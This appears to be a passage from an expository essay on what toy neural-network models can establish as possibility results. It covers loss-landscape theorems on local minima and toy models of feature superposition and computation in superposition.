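Grüne-Yanoff argues in *Appraising Models Nonrepresentationally* that a possibility claim can be worth making even if one hand-picked example is enough to establish it. On this account, we learn from a model when it justifies a change in our confidence in some hypothesis about the world, such as that something is impossible or that something is necessary. One of Grüne-Yanoff's examples is Schelling's checkerboard, which overturned a belief that something was necessary.

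Another example is Robert Trivers's 1971 model of cleaner fish, which eat the parasites off larger fish that could easily eat them. Trivers listed conditions under which natural selection would favour a host that spares its cleaner, for instance that new cleaners are difficult or dangerous to find and that hosts return to the same one. Nobody had yet established that these conditions held, but the model showed that natural selection could explain the behaviour, and it gave marine biologists a list of things to look for. A toy network can be useful in the same way if it comes with conditions that researchers can look for in a larger network.

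Grüne-Yanoff also thinks that we can learn from a model's failure. One simulation of a historical Native American settlement used soil and weather data and tried many rules for when households would leave after poor harvests. None of the rules reproduced the settlement's final abandonment, which should make us more confident that harvests alone cannot explain it. But an untried rule might have worked, so this support is weaker than what a successful model gives to a possibility claim. Similarly, 29 unsuccessful training runs are weak evidence of impossibility because another run might succeed.

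On this account, people learn nothing from a model that demonstrates what everybody already believes, and Grüne-Yanoff accepts that many models are like this. How much people learn from an example therefore depends on what they believed before. In 1969, specialists would have learned nothing new about what networks can represent from a hand-designed XOR network, but a general method for training such networks would have been new to them.

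Fumagalli rejects part of this defence. In *Minimal Models, Minimal Results*, Fumagalli argues that a minimal model cannot by itself justify a claim about what is objectively possible for a real target. Minimal models, as Grüne-Yanoff originally defined them, do not resemble the world, obey no natural laws and isolate no real factors. Their defenders had replied that critics were confusing objective possibility with epistemic possibility, but Fumagalli rejects that reply. Fumagalli does allow that highly idealized models that are not minimal in this sense may give valuable knowledge of what is possible.

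Whether a toy network has to resemble anything else depends on whether the claim is about a class of networks or a particular target. A network with two hidden ReLU units that computes XOR proves that some network of that kind can, because it is itself an example. Schlimm (2008), in *Learning from the existence of models*, describes a similar use of models in the history of psychology, where the existence of a model could show that a hypothesis was viable after people had dismissed it as impossible on a priori grounds. Fumagalli's objection does not apply to such cases, but it does apply when someone uses the toy to support a claim about what a particular language model could do. The toy then has to share something relevant with that model, such as its type of attention layer or its training rule.

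*Is credibility a guide to possibility?* asks what entitles scientists to draw conclusions about possibility from a toy model with no established theory behind it. Robert Sugden's influential answer appeals to the model's credibility. Neural network researchers can often do better, because they can name the components that the toy and the target share and test whether the effect depends on anything they don't share.

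### Assumptions that contain the result

A possibility result can also be empty because its author built the conclusion into the assumptions. Whether this is a fault depends on the claim. If someone sets the weights of an XOR network by hand so that it counts its inputs, the network still proves that counting is representable. But presenting the same network as evidence that training favours counting would be circular.

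The choice of data is harder to judge. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) illustrates this with two theorems about whether a mixture of experts could imitate an ordinary transformer layer. A mixture of experts consists of many small networks and a router that activates only a few of them for each input.

Suppose the inputs are Gaussian, here meaning random vectors in d dimensions with no preferred direction, and the layer returns its input unchanged. Boix-Adsera proved that a mixture of experts with fewer than d/2 active units cannot closely approximate this layer unless the number of possible combinations of experts is exponentially large in d. The active units respond to fewer than d/2 directions of the input, so the information in the remaining directions is lost.

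Suppose instead that every input is a combination of a few vectors from a fixed dictionary of nearly perpendicular vectors. If each vector has its own one-unit expert, and the router activates the experts whose vectors make up the input, the mixture can approximate any linear function, including the identity function. The error shrinks as the vectors come closer to being perpendicular. In the simplest case, each input is one of d perpendicular vectors, and the mixture needs only one active unit where an ordinary layer needs d.

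Theorists could have proved either that sparse experts are sufficient or that they are not, depending on which inputs they assumed. They often assume Gaussian inputs, which would have led to the negative result. The dictionary assumption nearly guarantees the positive one, because the inputs are sparse and the router is stipulated to pick the right experts, so a sparse computation suffices.

Boix-Adsera based the choice on earlier research, which had found that activations in language models are approximately sparse in this sense. The two theorems also lead to different predictions, so measurements can distinguish between them. Boix-Adsera trained mixtures of experts to imitate layers from three small language models, once on the layers' real inputs and once on Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance. On the real inputs, the mixtures did better than ordinary layers with the same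 number of active units, but on the Gaussian vectors they did not.

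## Solving a simplified case exactly: loss surfaces without bad local minima

One way to get a possibility result is to simplify a network until someone can prove a theorem about it. The best-known example is a proof that every local minimum of a deep linear network's loss is a global minimum, even though the loss surface has the kind of complicated shape on which gradient descent seems likely to get stuck.

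### Why nonconvexity looked like a problem

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is global, so convex losses have no bad local minima. The losses of networks with hidden layers are not convex. One reason is that swapping two hidden units together with their weights leaves the output unchanged, so good settings of the weights come in several copies. The settings halfway between two copies are usually worse.

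Results from complexity theory added to the worry. Finding the global minimum of an arbitrary nonconvex function is NP-hard, so no fast method works in every case unless P = NP. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed that training even a very simple neural network is NP-hard. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, recalls that such concerns were a major reason the field shrank, because many researchers preferred models with convex losses. But these hardness results concern the worst possible datasets, and by 2016 people were training large networks successfully without knowing why it worked.

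### Two weights, then three

The smallest example is a network with one input x, one hidden linear unit and one linear output. It computes abx, where a and b are its weights. For a single training example with x = 1 and the correct answer 1, the squared error is

L(a, b) = (ab − 1)².

This loss is not convex. It is 0 at (1, 1) and at (−1, −1), but 1 at (0, 0), which lies halfway between them. On a convex surface, the halfway point could not be higher than both ends.

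A minimum can occur only at a critical point, where the slope is zero in every direction. The loss (ab − 1)² has slope 2b(ab − 1) in the direction of a and 2a(ab − 1) in the direction of b. Both are zero only when ab = 1 or a = b = 0. The points with ab = 1 have zero loss, so they are global minima. The only other critical point is the origin, which is a saddle, meaning that the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The loss is 1 at the origin. Along a = b = t it is (1 − t²)², which is less than 1 for small nonzero t, and along a = −b = t it is (1 + t²)², which is more than 1 for any nonzero t.

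The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the surface curves. At the origin, the second derivative with respect to each weight is 0 and the mixed one is −2, so the Hessian has the rows (0, −2) and (−2, 0). The surface curves upwards along the eigenvector (1, −1), which has eigenvalue 2, and downwards along the eigenvector (1, 1), which has eigenvalue −2.

The downward curve makes this saddle easy to escape. Near the origin, each step of gradient descent multiplies a + b by about 1 + 2η, where η is the learning rate, so even a tiny departure from the line a = −b grows exponentially. Only starting weights exactly on that line lead into the saddle, and random starting weights fall there with probability zero.

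With a third layer the loss becomes (abc − 1)². Its minima are again the points with zero loss, and all its other critical points are saddles. But every second derivative is 0 at the origin, because each one contains at least one of the weights as a factor. The Hessian there is the zero matrix, so it can't be used to find a downhill direction. The loss does fall along a = b = c = t, where it equals (1 − t³)², but for small positive t it falls by only about 2t³, compared with 2t² for two layers.

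The difference affects training speed. Suppose all the weights start at 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.01. Gradient descent then takes about 200 steps to bring the weights to 0.5 in the two-layer network and about 4,900 steps in the three-layer one. If the weights start at 0.001, it takes about 320 steps in the two-layer network and 50,000 in the three-layer one.

### Linear networks of any size

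Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, described the whole loss landscape for linear networks with one hidden layer. A network of this kind that must reproduce its input through a hidden layer with fewer units than the input has dimensions can keep only some directions of the data. It does best by keeping the directions in which the data vary most, the first principal components. For data with a variance of 4 in one direction and 1 in the other, the best network with a single hidden unit keeps the first direction. A network that keeps the second is at a critical point, but turning the direction it keeps through an angle θ raises the variance it captures from 1 to 1 + 3 sin²θ, so the critical point is a saddle.

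Baldi and Hornik also conjectured that deeper linear networks have no bad local minima. Baldi cautioned at the time that the many saddles might still be a problem for simple gradient descent.

Kawaguchi proved the conjecture in 2016. Let X be the matrix of training inputs and Y the matrix of correct outputs. The theorem assumes that XXᵀ and XYᵀ have full rank, that the outputs have no more dimensions than the inputs, and that the matrix YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹XYᵀ, which describes how the best linear predictions vary, has distinct eigenvalues. Ordinary datasets easily meet these conditions. For squared error and any number and width of hidden layers, the theorem then has four parts:

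1. The loss is neither convex nor concave.
2. There are no bad local minima, so any local minimum has the lowest loss the network can reach.
3. All critical points other than the global minima are saddles.
4. If the product of all the weight matrices except the first and last has the highest rank that the narrowest hidden layer allows, the Hessian at any saddle has a negative eigenvalue.

In the three-weight example, the condition in the fourth part is that b is not 0, which fails at the origin. Kawaguchi concluded that every saddle has a direction of downward curvature in networks with one hidden layer, but that some saddles in deeper networks have none.

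Lu and Kawaguchi (2017), in *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima*, gave a simpler proof that does not assume distinct eigenvalues. A deep linear network computes the same function as a single matrix R, the product of its weight matrices. The narrowest layer limits the rank of R. If R has the highest rank allowed, small changes to the weights can produce any small change in R that stays within this limit, so if a nearby R has lower loss, some nearby weights do too. If R has lower rank at a local minimum, a slight adjustment to the weights reaches another local minimum with the same loss and the highest rank allowed. A bad local minimum of the deep network would therefore require one in the problem of fitting R directly, and Lu and Kawaguchi show that this problem has none, even with the rank limit.

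### The assumption that removed the nonlinearity

Kawaguchi also stated the four results for deep ReLU networks. This corollary builds on work by Anna Choromanska and colleagues, who used seven assumptions, some admittedly unrealistic, to argue that local minima become exponentially rarer at higher losses. Kawaguchi weakened two of the assumptions and dropped the other five.

The output of a ReLU network is a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes its input, multiplied by the weights along the path and by a switch Z, which is 1 if every ReLU on the path is active and 0 otherwise. Kawaguchi assumed that every switch is 1 with the same probability ρ, independently of the inputs and the weights. The average output is then ρ times the output of a linear network, and a scaling factor of 1/ρ cancels the ρ. Since Kawaguchi defined the loss on this average output, the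 loss equals that of a deep linear network.

The result depends on the independence assumption. In a real unit that computes ReLU(wx), w and x determine the switch, which is 1 when wx is positive and 0 when it is negative. If the switch is instead 1 with probability ρ, independently of w and x, the average output is ρwx, which is a straight line. The assumption removes the bend at zero, which is the only difference between a ReLU and a linear unit. The corollary is therefore a correct theorem about networks with random switches, which ReLU networks do not have.

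Even so, people conjectured that many nonlinear networks would also have few or no bad local minima, and that this was one of the main reasons for the success of deep learning, as Christof and Kowalczyk (2022) recount in *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima*.

### Bad local minima for almost every dataset

The XOR network that outputs ½ on every input shows that ReLU networks can have bad local minima. But its hidden units are inactive on all the inputs, and the example uses only one dataset, so one might dismiss it as a rare exception. The same objection applied to several early counterexamples.

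Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small Nonlinearities in Activation Functions Create Bad Local Minima in Neural Networks*, dropped the assumption of linear activations. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of at least two ReLU units and a single output, trained with squared error on distinct data points. If no linear function fits the data perfectly, the loss has infinitely many bad local minima, each with the same loss as the best linear fit.

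A ReLU network can have a bad local minimum on a dataset of only three points. Let the inputs be −1, 0 and 1 and the correct outputs 1, 0 and 1, so that the target is |x|. The best straight line is the constant 2/3, with a mean squared error of 2/9. Now take a network with two hidden units that both compute ReLU(x + 2), output weights of 0 and an output bias of 2/3. Both units are active on all three inputs and stay active after any small change to the weights, so the network still computes a straight line on the data. No straight line has an error below 2/9, so this setting of the weights is a local minimum. It is a bad one because the same network could compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x| and has zero loss.

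The bad local minimum remains even when the activation function is almost linear. Suppose we replace the ReLU with a function h that has slope 1 + ε for positive numbers and slope 1 for negative ones. However small ε > 0 is, the constant network is still a local minimum with a loss of 2/9, and (h(x) + h(−x))/ε still equals |x|. A loss of 2/9 becomes the lowest possible only at ε = 0, when the network is linear. The theorem that deep linear networks have no bad local minima therefore doesn't support the same claim about nonlinear networks, even almost linear ones.

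Christof and Kowalczyk extended the result to networks of any depth whose hidden layers have at least two units, to a wide range of losses, and to any continuous activation function that has a straight segment and is not a polynomial. They also explained why the linear fits are never optimal. With one hidden layer and squared error, the argument relies on the fact that wide enough networks can approximate any continuous function. For any dataset that a linear function does not fit, some single unit must therefore have an output that correlates with the remaining errors, because otherwise no sum of units could reduce them. Adding a small multiple of that unit's output to the linear fit lowers the loss, and a network with two units can represent both because the linear fit needs only one.

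### How often training gets stuck

These theorems prove that bad local minima exist, but not that training reaches them. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) addressed both questions in a setting that seemed favourable to gradient descent. A "teacher" network adds up the outputs of k ReLU units, whose weight vectors are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. A "student" network of the same form has to learn the teacher's function from random Gaussian inputs. The loss is zero when the student's weights match the teacher's.

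Safran and Shamir proved that bad local minima exist for every k from 6 to 20. They ran gradient descent until it had nearly stopped at a point with a loss well above zero. A computer then established three facts without rounding errors: the slope there is at most some tiny ε, the curvature is at least some positive λ in every direction, and the third derivatives nearby are at most B. At a distance t from the point, the loss is therefore higher than at the point itself by at least

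−εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6.

For suitable small t this number is positive, so the loss is higher everywhere on a small sphere around the point than at the point, and there must be a local minimum inside the sphere. For k = 6, the calculation shows that a minimum with a loss of about 0.025 lies within about 10⁻⁷ of the point that gradient descent found.

In that minimum, one student unit points roughly the opposite way from the teacher unit it should match, and the other five are tilted towards that teacher unit, which compensates. Only three of 1,000 runs ended there. The share of runs that ended in bad minima rose to 34.6% for k = 10 and 94% for k = 20. Giving the student one more unit than the teacher made bad minima much rarer. Safran and Shamir found none with two or more extra units, although they tested students of at most 20 units.

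Adding a unit can help because it gives the weights new directions to move in. We can split a unit with output weight s into two copies with output weights γs and (1 − γ)s, for any number γ. The network still computes the same function, but the copies' weights can now change independently, which often turns a bad local minimum into a saddle.

Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, show that this explains only part of what happens. They derived exact equations for the minima in the same teacher-student setting and sorted the bad minima by how many student units point the wrong way. The table gives the share of 10,000 random starts that ended in each kind of minimum when the teacher had 17 units, though some runs fit none of the rows.

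| Units pointing the wrong way | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

One extra unit eliminates the minima with a single misdirected unit, but minima with several such units remain. Huang and colleagues found that the remaining minima are new arrangements of the larger network, not old minima with an idle unit added. The exact success rate is less certain than the table suggests, because their comparison of training methods gives only 77.5% for ordinary gradient descent with 19 units.

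It can also be hard to tell whether a run has reached a local minimum. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) trained small networks with smooth activation functions from ordinary random starts. Many runs entered long channels where the loss keeps falling, but extremely slowly. In a channel, the input weights of two units become increasingly alike while their output weights grow without limit in opposite directions. Such a run looks as if it has settled in a flat local minimum unless someone inspects the weights carefully.

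### Global minima can be bad too

The theorems on loss surfaces concern the training loss, and a network at a global minimum of that loss can still do badly on new data. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, found starting weights from which training ends in such a network. They first trained image classifiers to fit random labels, then continued training with the correct labels. One experiment used ResNet18, a standard image network, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Plain stochastic gradient descent reached 84.8% accuracy on test images from random starting weights, but only 56.0% from the weights that had fitted random labels, although the network classified every training image correctly in both cases.

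Liu and colleagues built their starting weights without using the correct labels, so they did not know where the global minima for those labels were. Starting at a bad global minimum would have made the result trivial. From those weights, plain gradient descent moved only a short distance, just far enough to fit the correct labels.

The damage disappeared when training combined three common additions: random changes to the images, a penalty on large weights, and momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Test accuracy was then 95.3% from either start. The experiment refutes the claim that, from any starting weights, gradient descent finds a global minimum that generalizes well. It does not show that ordinary training is likely to fail, because nobody would normally start from the weights that caused the damage.

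Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also changes the loss surface. Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025), in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, studied its effect on ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They divided the possible weights into regions according to which units are active on which training examples. With n examples in d dimensions, earlier work had shown that without weight decay a width of about n/d is enough to make regions with bad local minima rare. With weight decay, almost every region contains a global minimum and no bad local minima once the width reaches about the smaller of nᵈ and 2ⁿ, which is usually impractically large. The required width is so much larger because many weight settings fit the data, but very few do so with the smallest possible weights.

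Boursier and colleagues proved that some datasets do require such widths. If the training inputs are all perpendicular to one another and the penalty is small enough, the probability that gradient descent approaches a global minimum is at most the width divided by 2 to the power n/2, which is less than one in a billion for 100 examples and a million hidden units. They also constructed data for which small starting weights lead to a point that is not a global minimum, however wide the network is. The network at that point still fits the data almost perfectly and behaves like a single ReLU unit. The point is not a global minimum only because the weights are larger than necessary, so failing to reach a global minimum of this loss need not be a practical problem.

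### A surface without bad minima can still be hard to descend

Deep linear networks are also limited as a model of ordinary ones because they compute only linear functions, none of which is especially hard to learn. A ReLU network can represent functions that gradient descent cannot learn in a reasonable time, but a theorem about linear networks cannot show whether bad local minima are the reason.

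*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a richer toy model, the tree tensor network. A deep linear network is a chain of matrices, each with one input and one output, whereas a tree tensor network arranges its parts in a tree, and each part can multiply several inputs together. This is enough to compute parity, the function Minsky and Papert used to show the perceptron's limits. But gradient descent cannot learn the class of parity functions over unknown subsets of the inputs in a number of steps polynomial in the number of inputs.

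Even so, Furman and colleagues proved that if one of these networks can represent the target exactly, every local minimum whose weights are the smallest that compute its function is a global minimum. They checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. The condition on the weights is necessary but mild, because gradient descent with very small steps preserves it if the starting weights satisfy it.

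They suggest that flat saddles cause the difficulty instead. For the parity of n inputs, they identified a saddle near which the loss falls by at most a constant times rᵏ at distance r, where k = n/2 + 1. The (ab − 1)² and (abc − 1)² examples have k = 2 and k = 3. With 32 inputs, k is 17, so at a distance of 0.1 the loss has fallen by at most a constant times 10⁻¹⁷. That such saddles make learning hard is a conjecture, since the proof concerns one saddle for one parity function and does not show that training passes near it. But the possibility claim in the title requires only one class of networks with both properties, and tree tensor networks are such a class.

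The linear theorem likewise showed that a loss can be nonconvex without having bad local minima, though the function (ab − 1)² is enough to prove that. Kawaguchi's theorem adds that this holds for linear networks of every depth and width, so stacking layers does not by itself create bad local minima. Anyone who expects gradient descent to get stuck in a ReLU network needs a reason that involves the nonlinearity, such as the straight segments that Yun and colleagues used, and evidence that training ends up in a bad local minimum.

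## Training a small network to produce the effect: features in superposition

Some networks are too complicated to prove theorems about but small enough that a researcher can train them and inspect every weight. A researcher who also generates the training data knows its true features and can check how the network stores each one. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Toy Models of Superposition* to test whether a network can represent more features than it has neurons.

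The question arose because many neurons in trained networks respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because networks store features along overlapping directions. Geometry leaves room for this, since a space with many dimensions contains far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. But overlapping features interfere: reading one of them also picks up a little of the others. Elhage and colleagues knew of no unambiguous demonstration that a neural network could work despite the interference. If none could, they wrote, the hypothesis "may be comfortably dismissed". One small trained network was enough to remove this objection, whereas a language model would have been a poor witness, because nobody has a list of its true features. (Evidence that language models use superposition is a separate matter.)

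### A network that stores features and recovers them

The network receives n features as a vector x, compresses them into m dimensions, and tries to recover them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The matrix W has m rows and n columns, and its column Wᵢ is the direction that represents feature i. To recover feature i, the network takes the dot product of Wᵢ and h, adds the bias bᵢ and applies the ReLU. In the data, each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others. An active feature has a random value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and an inactive feature is 0. The loss is the average of

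Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

For comparison, Elhage and colleagues trained the same network without the ReLU. This linear network does best by keeping only the m most important features, much as the linear networks that Baldi and Hornik studied keep the first principal components.

One experiment had 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. The linear network stored the top five features. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became rarer, it stored more than five by giving them overlapping directions. The less important features began to share dimensions first, often in antipodal pairs (two features pointing in opposite directions). The results looked much the same with 80 features and 20 dimensions.

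### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two equally important features and one dimension, so W is a pair of numbers. With W = [1, −1] and no bias, the network stores h = x₁ − x₂ and returns ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only the first feature is active, h is positive and the network returns x₁ and 0. If only the second is active, h is negative and the network returns 0 and x₂. Both outputs are correct.

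Errors occur only when both features are active, which has probability p². The network then returns the difference between the two values for the larger feature and 0 for the smaller one. Both outputs are too low by the smaller value. For two random numbers between 0 and 1, the square of the smaller one averages 1/6, so the expected loss is p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3.

Alternatively, the network can keep the first feature with W = [1, 0] and use the bias to guess the mean of the second, which is p/2. The loss is then the variance of the second feature, p/3 − p²/4. Sharing the dimension is better when

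p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, that is, when p < 4/7.

At p = 0.1, sharing has a loss of about 0.003, compared with 0.031 for keeping one feature. If the features are always active, sharing has a loss of 1/3 and keeping one has a loss of 1/12.

The threshold depends on the data and on the alternative to sharing. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through a version in which an active feature always has the value 1. Sharing has a loss of 2p². Ignoring one feature and always guessing 0 for it has a loss of p, so sharing is better when p is below 1/2. Guessing p instead of 0 reduces that loss to p(1 − p), and sharing is then better only when p is below 1/3.

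### Which assumptions do the work

Rarity helps because the loss from sharing shrinks with p², while the loss from dropping a feature shrinks only with p. This comparison assumes that the features are active independently of each other. The table gives the losses for three patterns of activity, with the values of active features still independent. The last column is for W = [1/√2, 1/√2], which stores both features along the same direction and returns their average as the estimate of each.

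| When the two features are active | Opposite directions | One kept, the other's mean guessed | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | p²/3 | p/3 − p²/4 | p/3 − p²/4 |
| Never together | 0 | p/3 − p²/4 | p/3 |
| Always together | p/3 | p/3 − p²/4 | p/12 |

Representing two features in opposite directions works perfectly if they never occur together, but is worse than dropping one of them if they always occur together. Elhage and colleagues saw the same tendencies in larger networks. Features that never occurred together tended to end up in opposite directions. Features that occurred together took perpendicular directions where there was room, and otherwise neighbouring ones. When there was very little room, the network merged them into a single direction.

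The ReLU matters just as much. Without it, W = [1, −1] returns −x₁ for the second feature whenever only the first is active, and the loss rises to 2p/3. Even with the best scaling and biases, a linear network that stores two independent features in opposite directions only matches the loss of keeping one feature. Shi and colleagues show that, in their version, the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

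The features must also be non-negative. If x₁ could be negative, x₁ = −0.5 and x₂ = 0.5 would both give h = −0.5, and the network could not distinguish them.

### Phase changes and shapes

Elhage and colleagues next varied the importance of the second feature as well as p. The trained networks left the second feature out, gave it the whole dimension, or stored both features in that dimension, with mostly sharp boundaries between the three outcomes. In the calculation above, if the second feature has importance I ≤ 1, storing both features gives a lower loss than leaving out the second when p < 4I/(2 + 5I). This threshold is 4/7 for I = 1 and 0.16 for I = 0.1. As p rises past it, the better solution jumps from [1, −1] to [1, 0], although the two losses are equal at the threshold. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with freezing water.

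They had compared only three solutions by hand: [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, −1]. In a comment published with their work, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case without biases exactly and found one they had missed. When both features are important and often active, the best weights are close to [1/√2, 1/√2]. This can happen because, as the table shows, storing the average needs no bias to reach a loss of p/3 − p²/4, whereas keeping one feature without a bias gives p/3. McGrath also found that some of the transitions are smooth, which explains a blurry region in the original diagram.

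With more dimensions, the features form regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions and measured how much of a dimension each feature receives:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. A feature perpendicular to all the others has D = 1, and each member of an antipodal pair has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Over a wide range of p the networks used antipodal pairs, which fit 60 features into 30 dimensions. For rarer features the values clustered at other fractions, including 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons.

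In a triangle, three directions lie 120° apart in a plane, and the dot product of any two is −1/2. A single active feature therefore contributes a negative amount to the other two outputs, and the ReLU removes it. If all three features are active with the same value, however, the directions cancel, and h is the same as when no feature is active. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are only 72° apart, with a dot product of about 0.31, so the ReLU alone does not remove the interference. A negative bias can, but a bias large enough to zero the neighbours' outputs when a feature has value 1 also zeroes the feature's own output when its value is below 0.31. The trained networks ended up with a slightly negative bias and somewhat longer vectors.

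These shapes are the best solutions rather than what a typical training run finds. Gradient descent had trouble with two-dimensional networks, so Elhage and colleagues trained each one several times and kept the run with the lowest loss.

Researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research replicated the basic results. The Redwood group found that the phase diagrams look quite different with other activation functions. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the shapes were partly a quirk of their set-up, and thought superposition itself was more likely to carry over. They thought it fair to conclude that neural networks behave this way in some regimes, but wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

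Mathematicians have since proved part of what the experiments suggested. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) studies the same formula with features that are either 0 or 1, and requires only that the output be positive exactly where a feature is active. If the directions are well spread and the bias is suitably negative, the formula meets this requirement for nearly all random inputs with up to about m/log n active features on average. The guarantee for every possible input covers only about √m active features, even for the best-spread directions. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) describes a similar gap for linear readouts. The number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to the number of active features for a typical input, but roughly with the square of that number in the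 worst case.

### From storing to computing

Elhage and colleagues wanted to study a network that computes with features rather than only storing them, so they needed a task that requires a nonlinear hidden layer. When they put a ReLU on the hidden layer but still trained the network to reproduce its input, it learned positive biases that kept its neurons in the range where a ReLU is linear. They therefore trained it to output the absolute value of its input, which a linear network can't compute but a ReLU network can, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

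Computing an absolute value this way takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons can handle 20 features without sharing. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 hidden neurons on 100 features of declining importance. When the features were rare enough, the networks shared neurons between features and computed approximate absolute values for more than 20 of them.

In one such network, a neuron reads two features with weights of 2 and −½ and writes to their outputs with weights of ½ and 2. If the first feature is 1, the first output correctly receives 1, but the second receives an unwanted 4. If the second feature is −1, the second output correctly receives 1, and the first receives an unwanted ¼. The interference therefore falls almost entirely on the second output. Another neuron cancels it by pushing that output below zero, and a final ReLU then sets the negative value to zero.

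Elhage and colleagues identified the sharing from the weights rather than the loss. Losses at different values of p are not comparable, because making features rarer changes the task.

### Every pair at once

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) went further and proved how much a layer can compute. Their task is to compute the AND of every pair of n inputs, where each input is 0 or 1 and at most a fixed number are active at once. A layer could do this with one neuron per pair, each computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) as in the XOR network, but a million inputs would then require about 5 × 10¹¹ neurons.

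Their construction instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so the neuron responds when at least two of its inputs are active. To find the AND of inputs 3 and 8, one averages the outputs of all the neurons connected to both. If these are the only active inputs, each of those neurons outputs 1, so the average is 1. A third active input raises the output of the neurons connected to it, but only a small share of the neurons connected to both 3 and 8 are also connected to that input. This share shrinks as the layer grows, and so does the error in the average.

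For an error of at most ε, the proof uses on the order of (log n)⁸/ε² neurons. This eventually grows far more slowly than the number of pairs, but the eighth power is enormous at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that (log₂ n)⁸ is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million inputs. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives 2.5 × 10¹² neurons, five times as many as one neuron per pair. The theorem describes growth as n goes to infinity and leaves out constant factors, so the number actually required may be much smaller. The existence proof is sound, but it does not show that sharing neurons would reduce the number needed in a network of a given size.

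Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights makes all the ANDs readable. They take this as a sign that real networks may well contain something like their construction. They acknowledge that the result also makes being able to read an AND from a layer little evidence that the rest of the network uses it.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a lower bound on the number of neurons needed. Suppose one architecture must be able to compute any list of K different ANDs, in any order, with only its parameters changing. The same K ANDs can be listed in K! orders, and each order needs different parameters, so the parameters must contain at least log₂(K!) bits, or roughly K log K. A network with a few square weight matrices and m neurons per layer has on the order of m² weights. With a fixed number of bits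 per weight, m must therefore be at least on the order of √(K log K). For a million ANDs, log₂(K!) is about 18.5 million bits, so a single matrix of 8-bit weights needs at least 1,520 rows and columns.

By this bound, m neurons can compute at most about m²/log m features, whereas m dimensions can store exponentially many rarely active features. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to the limit. Shi and colleagues point out that the bound applies to an architecture that has to handle every list, not to one fixed function. The network that Hänni and colleagues designed computes only one list, the list of all pairs, so it can be narrower than the bound would require without contradicting it.

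### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

These proofs concern what a network can represent. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) described an experiment that seemed to show a network learning to compute in superposition. They needed a test case for a method that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms, so they trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 rarely active features with values between −1 and 1.

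A fixed random matrix mapped each of the 100 features to a direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. A residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, supplied the x in x + ReLU(x), leaving the neurons to compute the ReLU. The obvious solution devotes one neuron to each of 50 features and ignores the other 50. The trained network responded to all 100 features and had a lower loss than that solution.

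Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" rather than "computation in superposition" because they suspected that the solution depended less on how rare the features were than it should, although their experiments on this were inconclusive. They chose the 1,000-dimensional space because the network beat the obvious solution there.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual connection. The 100 random directions are not exactly perpendicular. When the network reads the features back, the residual connection therefore delivers x − Mx instead of x, where the matrix M contains the small overlaps between directions, with their signs reversed. To reach the target, the neurons have to supply

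ReLU(x) + Mx.

The second term mixes the features and was an unintended part of the task. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, a typical overlap is about 1/√1000, or 0.03.

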